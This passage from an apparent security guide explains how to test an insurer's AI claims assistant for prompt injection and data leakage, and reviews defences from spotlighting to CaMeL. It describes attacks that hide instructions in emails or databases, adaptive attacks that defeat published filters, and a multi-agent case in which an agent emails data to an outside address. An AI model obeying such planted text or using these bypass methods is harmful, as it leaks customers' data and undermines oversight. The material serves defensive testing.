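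NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) is a preliminary draft that applies the institute's widely used Cybersecurity Framework to AI. KPMG explains that the draft is voluntary and covers three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. The map of the claims assistant falls under the first area. In each area, the draft follows the framework's six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover.

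NIST planned to release a fuller draft for public comment in 2026. It is also adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI systems, and gave an update on that work at the January workshop that Megas and colleagues summarise. A general framework can't supply the facts in the insurer's map, such as how often the model promises payment. It mainly helps the security staff fit those facts into the risk reports they already write. In the claims assistant's map, for example, nearly every entry concerns identifying or protecting, and none covers how the insurer would detect a theft of medical reports or recover from one.

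## How to test for injection and leakage, and what the results mean

The map of the claims assistant has the word "unknown" beside hostile emails. The quickest way to fill in that entry is to download a list of known attacks, send them to the assistant and count how many work. But a real attacker can use attacks that aren't on the list, so a count of zero, which may well be the result with a recent model, could falsely reassure the insurer's director.

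### What a test has to specify

An attack success rate depends on who attacks, by what route and how often, so the teams should write those conditions down before they start testing.

They can start by wording the attacker's goal as precisely as the forbidden behaviours on the map, such as "text from the neighbour's medical report appears in a draft to the customer". Changing a claim record is a separate goal and needs its own count, because a good result on one goal is weak evidence about another. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *AgentDojo* that attacks rarely succeeded when the goal was unusually sensitive, such as emailing someone a login code.

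The plan should also state what access the attacker has. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels. An attacker with full access has the model's parameters and can watch its internal calculations. An attacker with less access can send the model any text and see the probabilities it assigns to tokens, and one with the least access sees only the text it produces. The customer with the flooded kitchen has even less access, because they see only the letters a handler decides to send. The testers should still assume an attacker with more access than this customer, since a former employee or a customer of the same software supplier might have it.

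The channel could be the body of an email, an attachment, a photograph or a claim record, and a model that resists attacks through one may fail through another. The number of attempts should match what the real system would allow. If the mail server would let one person send 200 emails before anybody noticed, a test that stops at ten is too short. The plan also has to state whether the attacker can rewrite the email after each failure.

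It can be hard to tell whether an attack succeeded. In *第二週回顧*, a post on a Taiwanese developer site, Eric (2026) describes running ten attack scenarios five times each against a program that summarises documents. In one run, the output contained the exact string meant to mark a successful attack, but only because the model had quoted it while refusing. A program that searched for the string would have counted the refusal as a successful attack. A model's own report is also unreliable. Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* relied on server logs because assistants in two earlier tests had misreported their own behaviour. A second LLM can judge the output, but text that hijacks the first model might also hijack the judge.

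At the insurer, ordinary code can check most of the test results. As in the tests for accidental leaks, the testers can put a canary in the neighbour's invented medical report and search for it in the context and the draft. For injection, they should also search the outgoing mail, and count the leaks found in each place separately. The model could reveal the broken wrist without repeating the canary, so somebody still has to read a sample of the drafts.

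The test also needs emails without injected instructions, to show whether the assistant still does its normal work and how often it leaks data by accident. Checking for text that the model memorised in fine-tuning requires the exposure test instead.

### How AgentDojo works

Much of the research on prompt injection uses AgentDojo, a benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues. It simulates a Slack workspace, a travel agency, an online bank, and an office with email, a calendar and files. The agent uses tools that read and change the simulated data, so it has to take several steps to complete a task, as it would in a real deployment.

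Each security case pairs a user task with an attacker goal. In the simulated office, the user might ask how many appointments they have today, while the attacker wants a Facebook security code sent to an outside address. The benchmark places the attacker's text in a location that the agent will look at during the user's task and that an outsider could plausibly write to. The office has 40 user tasks and 6 attacker goals, which makes 240 pairs. All four settings together have 97 user tasks and 629 pairs.

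When the agent finishes, code compares the simulated data with its earlier state. Did an email containing the security code go out? Did the agent count the appointments correctly? The benchmark reports three results:

- the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks
- the share of pairs in which it completes the user's task, with no harmful side effects, during an attack
- the share of pairs in which the attacker gets what they want

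The 2024 scores are now out of date. At that time, every model solved less than 66% of the tasks even without an attack, and attacks succeeded less than 25% of the time against the best-performing agents. More capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest this is because weaker models often failed to complete the attacker's task even when they followed the injected instructions.

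A low attack success rate can therefore mean that the agent isn't capable of doing what the attacker wants. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes checking for this by giving the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request. If the agent can't send the security code when the user asks, its failure to send the code to an attacker isn't evidence of resistance. The insurer's testers should run the same check before they treat a low success rate as a good result.

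### Why a fixed list of attacks misleads

Debenedetti and colleagues meant other researchers to add new attacks to AgentDojo, because it is easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack. Most researchers who tested defences used only a fixed set of handwritten attacks. A filter can do well on such a test by recognising the style of those attacks, and an attacker who writes differently will get past it.

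The score may also have little to do with the defence. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence. A company could put a useless filter in front of that model and truthfully report that 99.7% of attacks failed.

A longer list of attacks doesn't necessarily help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that a large collection of successful attacks may repeat the same attack many times. Training on more attacks even left agents easier to hijack.

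Fixed attacks have also become a less informative test for jailbreaking. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) covers 7,826 harmful requests to Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked, and most successes came from adaptive attacks, in which a program revised its request over several tries.

### How AutoDojo adapts its attacks

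Ma and colleagues kept the simulated settings of AgentDojo and a related benchmark, AgentDyn, but replaced the fixed attack text with text written by a separate LLM, Gemini 3.1 Pro. This LLM receives a ranked list of earlier attempts, analyses why some did better than others, and writes a new one. The benchmark then tests the new text on several user requests, because a real attacker can't know what the user will ask. After six rounds, it keeps the new text that worked most often.

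This attacker doesn't know which defence it faces and can't see inside the agent. It learns only how often its text succeeded. The insurer's customer could learn as much from the letters they receive, although each failed attempt would give a handler another chance to become suspicious.

After six rounds, AutoDojo's attacks succeeded more often than the fixed attacks against several defences. With an agent running GPT-4o-mini, a detector called PIGuard stopped all the fixed attacks, but 28.0% of AutoDojo's succeeded. For another filter, DataFilter, the success rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4%. Some defences that restrict the agent's actions held up much better.

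In the same benchmark, PIGuard and a similar detector, ProtectAI, reduced the share of tasks the agents completed by a quarter to a half, even when nobody was attacking, because they removed harmless text that the agents needed. A buyer who saw only PIGuard's 0% would not have known about this reduction or about PIGuard's weakness to new attacks.

Vague requests made attacks more likely to succeed. AutoDojo succeeded against PIGuard in 17.3% of cases where the user specified exactly what to do, and in 54.2% where the user left the choice of action to whatever the agent read. "Tell the customer we have the invoice" is an exact request, while "deal with this email" lets the email's content determine almost everything the agent does. The insurer's test should use the wording that handlers use when they are tired.

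GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, so the 28.0% shouldn't be read as a forecast for a current deployment. A determined attacker would also continue past six rounds, and could exceed that figure against PIGuard.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers far more resources. The 14 researchers, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published their results in October 2025, and the USENIX Security conference accepted the paper for 2026. They tried to break 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero, using attacks adapted to each one.

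For each defence, the researchers picked the attack method they thought most likely to work. Some methods were automated and revised the attack based on earlier results. The researchers also held a competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences by hand. They checked the successful attacks themselves, in case any had only fooled the scoring program.

| What the defence does | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
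|---|---|---|
| Changes the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Changes the prompt | RPO (against jailbreaks) | 96% to 98% |
| Trains the model on attacks | StruQ | 100% |
| Trains the model on attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Trains the model on attacks | Circuit Breakers (against jailbreaks) | 100% |
| Filters text with a detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
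| Filters text with a detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Runs a hidden check | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
| Runs a hidden check | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The gap is too large to be due to chance.

These rates don't describe what an ordinary criminal would achieve. The researchers were testing whether each defence could be broken, not how much work it would take, so they didn't limit the attackers to a realistic budget. Attackers facing the detectors also saw the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which a customer emailing an insurer would not see. This probably helps explain why PIGuard did so much worse here than against AutoDojo. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are useful for stopping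 unsophisticated attacks.

Readers can't use the table to rank the defences either, because the researchers generally used each defence's original test, and those tests differ. The table does show that a near-zero rate against fixed attacks is very poor evidence of security. All 12 defences try to make the model resist an attack or to detect one, so the result doesn't apply to controls that limit what the agent may do, such as a search that can open only one claim.

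On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human competitors, as a group, succeeded in all of them. This doesn't mean that each person could break every defence. The result gives the insurer a reason to have several people attack the assistant, in addition to using an automated search.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If the teams make 300 attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, the chance of 300 failures in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. When no attempt succeeds, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives roughly the upper limit on the success rate at 95% confidence. To get that limit down to 0.1%, the teams would need about 3,000 attempts without a success.

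The same shortcut works for accidental leaks. The data scientists tested 500 honest emails and found no draft with the wrong customer's details, so the true rate could be as high as 0.6%. If the insurer sends 1,000 letters a week, up to six of them could contain someone else's details.

An attacker needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

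1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attack email has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A test in which all 300 attack emails fail therefore can't rule out that a customer who sends 100 would probably succeed at least once.

Independence means that the result of one attempt doesn't change the chances of the next. This often isn't true of attacks. Imagine that one hostile email in 100 always works and the other 99 never do. The average success rate is 1%, but picking one email at random and sending it 100 times still gives only a 1% chance of success, because every attempt has the same result as the first. An attacker who already knows which email works needs only one attempt.

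Published results for Claude Opus 4.6 show that repeated injection attempts were not independent. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and safety tests. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would reach 79% after eight attempts and nearly 100% after 200. The actual figure after 200 was 78.6%, probably because some scenarios were easy to break and others resisted every attempt.

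Repetition can also make a test look larger than it is. If the insurer's 300 attempts were ten emails sent 30 times each, the teams would know a lot about those ten emails and little about others. Even if none of the ten succeeded, as many as 26% of similar emails might work. Different emails can also be the same attack in different words, the problem Zorz describes.

An attacker who learns from failures can do better than the formula predicts. *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, set LLM attackers against LLM defenders in 21 scenarios. The attacker saw each response and could change its approach, while the defender had no memory of earlier rounds. The attack success rate was between 0% and 1% counting only the first round, and between 8.3% and 19.0% when attackers had 15 rounds.

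Part of that rise comes from having more tries. At a 1% success rate per round, an attacker who learned nothing would still have a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 independent tries. The first-round rates are too imprecise to show how much of the rise came from learning, but a one-round test would have badly underestimated the risk from an attacker who keeps trying.

The insurer can also make later attempts less likely to succeed. If the application stops creating drafts for a sender after five suspicious emails, a sixth attempt from that address will fail. The security staff would then need to test how easily the attacker could switch to another address.

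### Results for current models

The table shows attack success rates, so lower is better. The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat's report. The coding result for Anthropic's June models comes from Digital Applied (2026), Astra's from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and Sol's from Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026).

| Model and date of the result | Test | Attempts | Safeguards | Attack success |
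|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Coding | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Graphical interface | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Graphical interface | Up to 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Graphical interface | Up to 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | Not specified | 0.41% |
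| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Indirect injection | Average per query | Not specified | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol, October 2026 | Indirect injection | Not specified | Not specified | 2.87% |

Opus 4.6 is the oldest model in the table, but its results are the most informative because they are reported separately by setting, number of attempts and safeguards. The model was never broken in one setting but usually broken in another, so the coding score would not help an insurer whose assistant fills in forms on a screen. The safeguards helped, though the difference may rest on very few scenarios, since 78.6% and 57.1% would fit 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14.

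If the 0.41% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the share of single attempts that worked, 200 independent attempts would give an attacker a 56% chance of success. If it is the share of scenarios that the attacker broke at least once in 200 attempts, the models are far more secure. Readers need to know which of these a figure measures before they use it. Opus 4.8 scored 2.09% on the same test, so the newer models are an improvement either way.

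OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23%, and 99.99% of direct ones. It has dropped two of its older injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores. This is real progress, but a 0.21% success rate per query for indirect attacks still gives a 19% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts, and 88% in 1,000. OpenAI used the same approach, an automated attacker called GPT-Red, to train Astra to resist injections and to test it, so Astra may do less well against an attacker with a different style.

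An organisation can't assume that a cheaper or smaller model from the same family is as secure. If OpenAI measured Sol in the same way as Astra, attacks on Sol succeeded about 14 times as often. A team that swapped one for the other would need to rerun the injection tests.

Outside testers have broken even very resistant models. Gray Swan ran a public competition with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, in which competitors had to hijack an agent without its user noticing. They made more than 272,000 attempts and broke every model. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on one of Gray Swan's injection benchmarks, though in Anthropic's own tests it was broadly comparable to Opus 4.8.

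PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests agents on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. PromptArmor describes it as the only known benchmark with a successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The company has a commercial reason to publicise successful attacks, but one reproducible attack is enough to show that a model isn't immune.

Developers update these figures often, so buyers should look up the figures for the exact version they intend to run. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reviews the system card for Anthropic's newest models, which has a section on prompt injection.

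### Which results can be compared

The table's figures for Astra (0.21%) and Opus 4.6 (78.6%) are not directly comparable, so the ratio between them doesn't measure relative security. The first is an average for single queries, the second counts any success in 200 attempts, and the attackers and tasks also differed. The rates from AutoDojo and from Nasr and colleagues don't belong in either column, because they are mainly about defences and were measured on older models. Jailbreak rates measure a different failure.

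A comparison is fair when only one thing changes, as with Astra's improvement from 96.23% to 99.79% and the effect of safeguards on Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) applies this principle to 14 models, adapting the attacks but isolating one variable at a time. The insurer can do the same on a small scale by changing only the model and keeping the emails, tools and number of attempts fixed.

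Even a fair comparison of overall rates can hide large differences between scenarios. In the benchmark by Jain and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall attack success rates, 8.3% and 11.1%. But in one scenario, attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and only 7% against GPT-5.4. Each scenario had few runs, so the true rates could be 36% to 80% for Opus and 1% to 30% for GPT-5.4. These ranges don't overlap, so the difference is probably real. Model rankings also varied between scenarios, with agreement of only 0.21 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The insurer should therefore choose its model by how it handles claims email, even if another model has a better average.

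### Dividing the work between the teams

Security staff should define the attacker, including its goals, the channels it can use and how many attempts it gets. They should also write some of the attacks, along with colleagues or contractors who didn't build the assistant. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human attackers the details of every defence, so the data scientists would have to hand over the system prompt and any filter settings.

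Data scientists should design the sample, including how many different emails to use and how often to repeat each. The insurer would learn more from 60 emails run five times each than from ten run 30 times, though both take 300 attempts. The emails should be realistic enough that the model is unlikely to recognise a test. Data scientists should also set some attacks aside and not look at them while they adjust the prompt or filter. Otherwise the defence may work only on the attacks they have seen.

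The data scientists can run the test, including an automated attacker like AutoDojo's. Using more than one attacker model would be worthwhile, because Jain and colleagues found up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks by pooling three as with the best one alone. The application's developers need to supply a copy of the assistant with invented claims and a mail server that can't send anything outside, because a successful attack on the real assistant could alter a real claim.

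Both teams should agree on the code that judges the attacks before anyone sees a result. A claims handler should judge whether the replies to honest emails are good enough, since neither team normally writes to customers. Someone who didn't build the defence should settle any dispute about whether a draft reveals private information. The data scientists can then calculate the range of attack success rates that fits the results. For example, if 6 of 200 different hostile emails succeeded, the true rate for such emails could be from about 1.4% to 6.4%.

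Testers don't need to measure a rate for some controls. Once the insurer has limited each search to one customer's claim, the neighbour's canary should never enter the context, whatever the email contains. A single appearance means the code is wrong, and the developers should fix it before anyone runs the other 299 attempts.

The teams can now replace "unknown" on the map with a test result for everything that still depends on the model. An entry might read: "Hostile text in email body: With the filter on, 0 of 60 emails succeeded. We ran each email five times, and the attacker revised each one six times. Up to 5% of similar emails could still work. 94% of honest emails got a usable reply."

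## Which defences lower the chance of injection and which limit the damage

The insurer's teams can try to make hostile emails less likely to succeed by changing how the application presents emails to the model, how developers train the model, or which emails reach it. They can also assume that a hostile email will eventually succeed, and limit what the assistant can do when that happens.

### Marking untrusted text

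The simplest defence, which researchers call spotlighting, is to show the model which words came from outside. The application can put a label at each end of a customer's email, insert an unusual character between the words, or convert the email into a simple code that the model can read before adding it to the context. The system prompt then tells the model to treat marked text as information and never as instructions. A related method, sandwiching, repeats the handler's request after the email so that the model reads a trusted instruction last.

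Marking untrusted text, known as spotlighting, takes an afternoon to add but may achieve little. Lim, Chang and Lee (2026), in *SPILLWAY*, ran AgentDojo's standard attack on GPT-4o-mini and two open Qwen models in four simulated settings. Spotlighting lowered the average attack success rate from 30.5% to 28.3%. A current model might follow the marks more reliably. But the defence still depends on the model following them, and attackers who adapted to spotlighting have beaten it more than 95% of the time.

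Extra instructions can also make an assistant less useful, even when it refuses nothing. *Gandalf the Red*, which draws on 279,000 attacks from an online game, found this effect with defences such as a stricter system prompt. The insurer should therefore rerun its honest emails after adding any marks, to check that the assistant still handles them well.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

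Developers can also train the model to ignore instructions in text marked as outside data. In StruQ, the application separates trusted instructions from outside data with reserved markers, and removes any copies of those markers from the data. Developers then fine-tune the model on examples where the data contains an instruction and the correct answer ignores it. SecAlign, a later method, uses pairs of answers to train the model to prefer one that serves the user over one that obeys the injected instruction.

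The instruction hierarchy extends this to several ranks, like those of messages in OpenAI's format. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) reports improvements of 10% to 63% over untrained models, depending on the test. Success rates ranged from 72% to about 95%. Those figures come from early work, and the newest commercial models do much better on their developers' own tests.

Red Hat also objects that the model's trainers decide the ranks, although the application's developers know which data deserves trust. At the insurer, an adjuster's note and a customer's email both reach the model as tool results, so the hierarchy gives them the same rank. ASIDE, a research method, leaves more of that choice to the application. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, and ASIDE rotates the lists for whatever the application labels as data. The same word then has different numbers in an instruction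 and in an email. The model needs extra fine-tuning to use this difference, so a customer who rents a model can't add ASIDE to it.

Training may teach a model to recognise familiar attacks instead of the general rule. Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *CODEL*, rewrote 48 of AgentDojo's attacks so that the harmful action came several steps later, as part of plausible work. They kept the attacker's goal and the place where the text appeared the same. Against Meta-SecAlign, a newer version of SecAlign, the number of successful attacks rose from 3 to 10. Against TSGuard, which checks each step an agent takes, it rose from 4 to 26.

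Yang and colleagues then built CoDeL, which trains the attack and the defence in turn. In each round, a program searches for injections that the current model still follows, favouring those that take longest to show their effect. The model then trains on its own failures. It gains 2 points for refusing the attacker's goal and loses 8 for carrying it out. It also gains or loses points depending on whether it advances the user's task. Without these task points, a model can score well by abandoning the task. When the researchers removed them, the share of tasks the model completed safely under attack fell from 83.1% to 49.2%.

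On a small Qwen model, CoDeL cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 36.4% to 4.2% and raised the share of ordinary tasks completed from 63.2% to 77.9%. Against AutoDojo's adaptive attacks, which were not used in training, the attack success rate was 8.1%, or about one in 12, compared with 18.9% for Meta-SecAlign. CoDeL's training did use the same simulated settings, so it might do worse on insurance email.

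### Detectors and false alarms

A detector is a separate model that reads each email and scores how closely it resembles an injection. The application blocks or flags emails that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more legitimate emails.

Suppose a larger insurer receives 20,000 emails a day, of which 2 are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of malicious emails and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. On an average day it catches the 2 real attacks and raises about 200 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms are real. In a test with 1,000 emails of each kind, the same detector would raise 1,000 alarms, and 99% of them would be real. The percentages differ only because attacks are much rarer in live use than in the test.

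For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one honest email in 10,000. To show that it was that accurate, the data scientists would need to run it on about 30,000 honest emails without a false alarm, so a vendor's test on a few thousand examples is too small. They should test it on the insurer's own mail, because customers often write things like "ignore my previous email".

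Whether 200 false alarms are a problem depends on what each one triggers. If an analyst spent five minutes on each, they would take almost 17 hours a day. The application could instead send flagged emails to a handler, who would answer them without the assistant. About 1% of customers would then wait a little longer, but nobody would have to investigate them. Security staff may not think of this option if they are used to investigating every alarm. The data scientists can't choose a sensible threshold until they know which response the insurer has chosen.

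The detector would still miss a malicious email about every 50 days, and more if attackers learned to evade it. Red Hat notes that a detector usually has to be smaller and faster than the model it protects, and may fail to understand text that the larger model understands. In August 2026, hidden instructions got past checks that scan text without processing it, and led xAI's Grok to leak users' data, according to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026).

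### Dropping privileges

Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* reports that the NCSC wants developers to focus on safeguards that work the same way every time. One of these is the rule David C cites, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. To enforce this rule, the insurer's application would have to record who wrote each piece of text in the model's context, and switch from the handler's permissions to the customer's when the customer's email is added.

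If the assistant reads the adjuster's confidential notes before the email, dropping its permissions is too late, because the notes are already in the context. The application has to read the email first or start a new context for it. The permissions also shrink with every new author. If the context holds an email from the customer and a quote from a repair firm, the assistant should see only what both of them may see, which could be almost nothing.

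Developers can get around this by splitting the work between two models. One reads the email with the customer's permissions and fills in a short form, such as "question about: invoice" and "invoice attached: yes". The other has the handler's permissions and receives only the form. Red Hat describes this as type-directed privilege separation. The form can contain numbers, dates and choices from a list, but no free text in which an attacker could write an instruction. The drawback is that the second model doesn't receive anything the form has no field for, such as the customer's remark that they are staying with a sister until the kitchen dries out.

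### Blocking outbound connections

An organisation can also block the routes by which data could leave. The insurer's application could refuse to load images from outside addresses, send replies only to the address on file, and run any code in a sandbox with no network access. These rules don't depend on the model, but the Copilot attacks showed that a permitted service can pass data on to a forbidden one. Security staff therefore have to check what each permitted service does with the addresses it receives.

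For agents that run programs on a computer, the operating system can enforce the limits. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes Argus, a system that monitors the requests a program must make to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. If a request doesn't fit the task the user set, Argus stops the program and tells the agent, which can look for another way to finish the task. Rewording an injected instruction doesn't help an attacker if carrying it out still requires the same forbidden connection.

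In tests on four models, Argus blocked 74.1% of attacks on average, with a range from 61.1% to 100%. Agents kept 96.8% to 98.4% of their usefulness on ordinary tasks. An organisation can add Argus to an existing agent without rewriting anything, but it would do little for the claims assistant, because a fraudulent change to a claim record uses the same database connection as a legitimate one.

### Human approval

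Asking a person to confirm an action should stop an injection if the person notices something wrong. The insurer's handlers had good reason to find the confirmation box tiresome. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) warn in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. Suppose a handler approves 300 changes a day and one in 10,000 is malicious. On average, the handler would work for more than a month before seeing a malicious change, and would probably have stopped reading the changes by then.

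Even experts can fall for an attack when they are tired. Willison (2025) mentions in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

The insurer could bring the box back for a few actions, such as changing a bank account or an approved amount. Ordinary code should write the text in the box, since an injection could make the model describe a harmful change as routine. The text should include details a handler can check, such as "Change the payee to an account that appears only in today's email" rather than "Allow this update?" Security staff could occasionally add an obviously wrong request to the queue to measure how many handlers catch it.

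### CaMeL on a claims email

The application can write such a message only if it records where the account number came from. CaMeL, a system presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), tracks the source of every value an agent uses. It builds on a design Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans and uses tools while another reads untrusted text.

Suppose the handler asks the claims assistant to record the total on the invoice in the customer's latest email, and to draft a reply confirming it. The planning model sees the handler's request and the descriptions of the tools. It doesn't see the email. It writes a short program, which might look like this in simplified form:

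```
email = latest_email(claim)
total = ask_reader("What is the invoice total?", email, answer=number)
record_claimed_amount(claim, total)
reply = ask_reader("Write a reply confirming this total.", total)
create_draft(recipient=address_on_file(claim), text=reply)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. At the second line, it gives the email to the quarantined reader, a model with no tools. The reader may well try to follow the hidden paragraph's request for the neighbour's medical report, but it can't search for anything, and the interpreter accepts only a number from it. The program contains no search for another claim, so the interpreter doesn't run one.

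The interpreter also tags each value with its source and who may read it. The total came from the customer's email, so its tag marks it as untrusted. Before each action, the interpreter checks the tags against the insurer's policies. One policy might allow a customer's figure in the "amount claimed" field but never in the "amount approved" field. If the hidden paragraph makes the reader return £9,000 instead of £900, the inflated figure appears as the amount claimed, which the customer could have requested openly.

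Now suppose the handler asks the assistant to reply to a new address given in the email. The plan is still safe, but the attacker can influence which address the reader returns. Willison's original design did not prevent this. In CaMeL, the interpreter tracks that the address came from an untrusted email, so it blocks the message or requires the handler's approval. If the reply drew on the adjuster's notes, which are tagged as off limits to the customer, the interpreter would also hold back the draft.

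This arrangement could also reduce what the insurer sends to outside companies. Willison notes that reading is easier than planning, so a smaller model on the organisation's own computers could do the reading. The company that runs the planning model would then receive the handler's request but not the customer's email.

### What CaMeL guarantees and what it costs

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add an action to the plan. The text can still affect which planned steps run, for example when the program requests an invoice only if none is attached. With suitable policies, the interpreter also controls where data may go. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes the result as a large improvement over defences that rely on the model's judgement, because the system can block a leak even after an attacker has changed a recipient or file name.

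The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The handler's request must be trustworthy, so a handler who pastes part of the email into it defeats the design. Somebody must also write correct policies and keep them up to date, and Willison says he finds such policies hard despite two decades of experience in application security. Finally, the interpreter must track every way one value depends on another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Garby and colleagues showing that the interpreter can miss some indirect dependencies.

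Peters-Gill and colleagues found another gap when several agents work together. They gave each of three agents its own CaMeL system, without policies on where data could go, and asked the group to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The database held a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent never read the instruction, but it passed the summary to the messaging agent as part of a request. The messaging agent treated the request as trusted, so its planner read the planted instruction and added the email to the outside address to its plan.

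The repair by Peters-Gill and colleagues sends the request and the data through separate channels, so the second agent's planner never sees the data. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% with no defence, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL system for each agent, and zero with the repair. The attacks were not adaptive. No attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence, but they caution against reading this as immunity.

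On a benchmark of industrial maintenance work, CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so better planners may make CaMeL more practical. Most failures happened because the planner had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. A program might request a repair quote from March, receive one from April, and continue without detecting the mismatch.

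Other tests give very different figures. In AutoDojo, Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of five models. Agents using it completed no tasks on AgentDyn, a benchmark where they often have to change their plans after reading something. The insurer can expect a modest drop in completed tasks for requests like the one about the invoice, but a request like "Deal with this email" gives the planner almost nothing to plan.

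### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to build an agent on the principle that untrusted text it has read must not be able to trigger any harmful action. CaMeL is an example of the fifth.

| Pattern | How it limits the agent | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Get a wrong choice from the list, if the attacker writes the request |
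| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change the content of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns, say, yes or no | Get one document wrongly classified |
| Dual LLM | A planner with tools handles outside text only by reference, while a reader has no tools | Supply a false value, such as an address |
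| Code, then execute | The planner writes a program before anyone reads outside data | Change the content that passes through the program |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's request once the model has turned it into, say, a database query | Influence the query |

The closest of their ten case studies to the claims assistant is an assistant that handles email and a calendar. For that assistant, they suggest the patterns in the second, fourth and fifth rows. An organisation can use different patterns for different jobs. For example, the insurer could use map-reduce to find every invoice in a customer's file, with a model reading each document separately and answering only whether it is an invoice. A malicious document could then be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it could not affect how the model read the others.

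All six make the agent less general on purpose. Developers who have promised their managers an assistant that can do anything will find that hard to accept.

### Checking values without fixing the plan

Two systems from late 2026 try to keep some of CaMeL's protection without making the agent plan everything in advance. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent choose its own steps but checks the sensitive values in each action, such as the recipient of a payment. A model that reads only the user's request and other trusted information sets a rule for where each value may come from. The acceptable sources are the request, a verified sender whom the user named, and the user's protected records. Ordinary code then enforces the rules. For example, if the user named their plumber, an attacker could write an email that claims to come from the plumber but couldn't send it from the plumber's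 verified address.

On AgentDyn, a GPT-4o-mini agent completed 46.7% of tasks with no defence, and attacks on it succeeded 49.6% of the time. With ROPE, it completed 36.7% of tasks and attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time. With DRIFT, a defence that checks each action against an expected plan, it completed only 18.3% of tasks.

SPILLWAY, built by Lim and colleagues, relies on tools returning some data in dedicated fields, such as an email's sender in one field and its body in another. The system normally allows an action only if the user named the destination or a tool returned it in a field meant for identities. An account number that appears only in the body of an email fails this check, though a second model can overrule some refusals. SPILLWAY also deletes text that looks like an instruction before the agent reads it.

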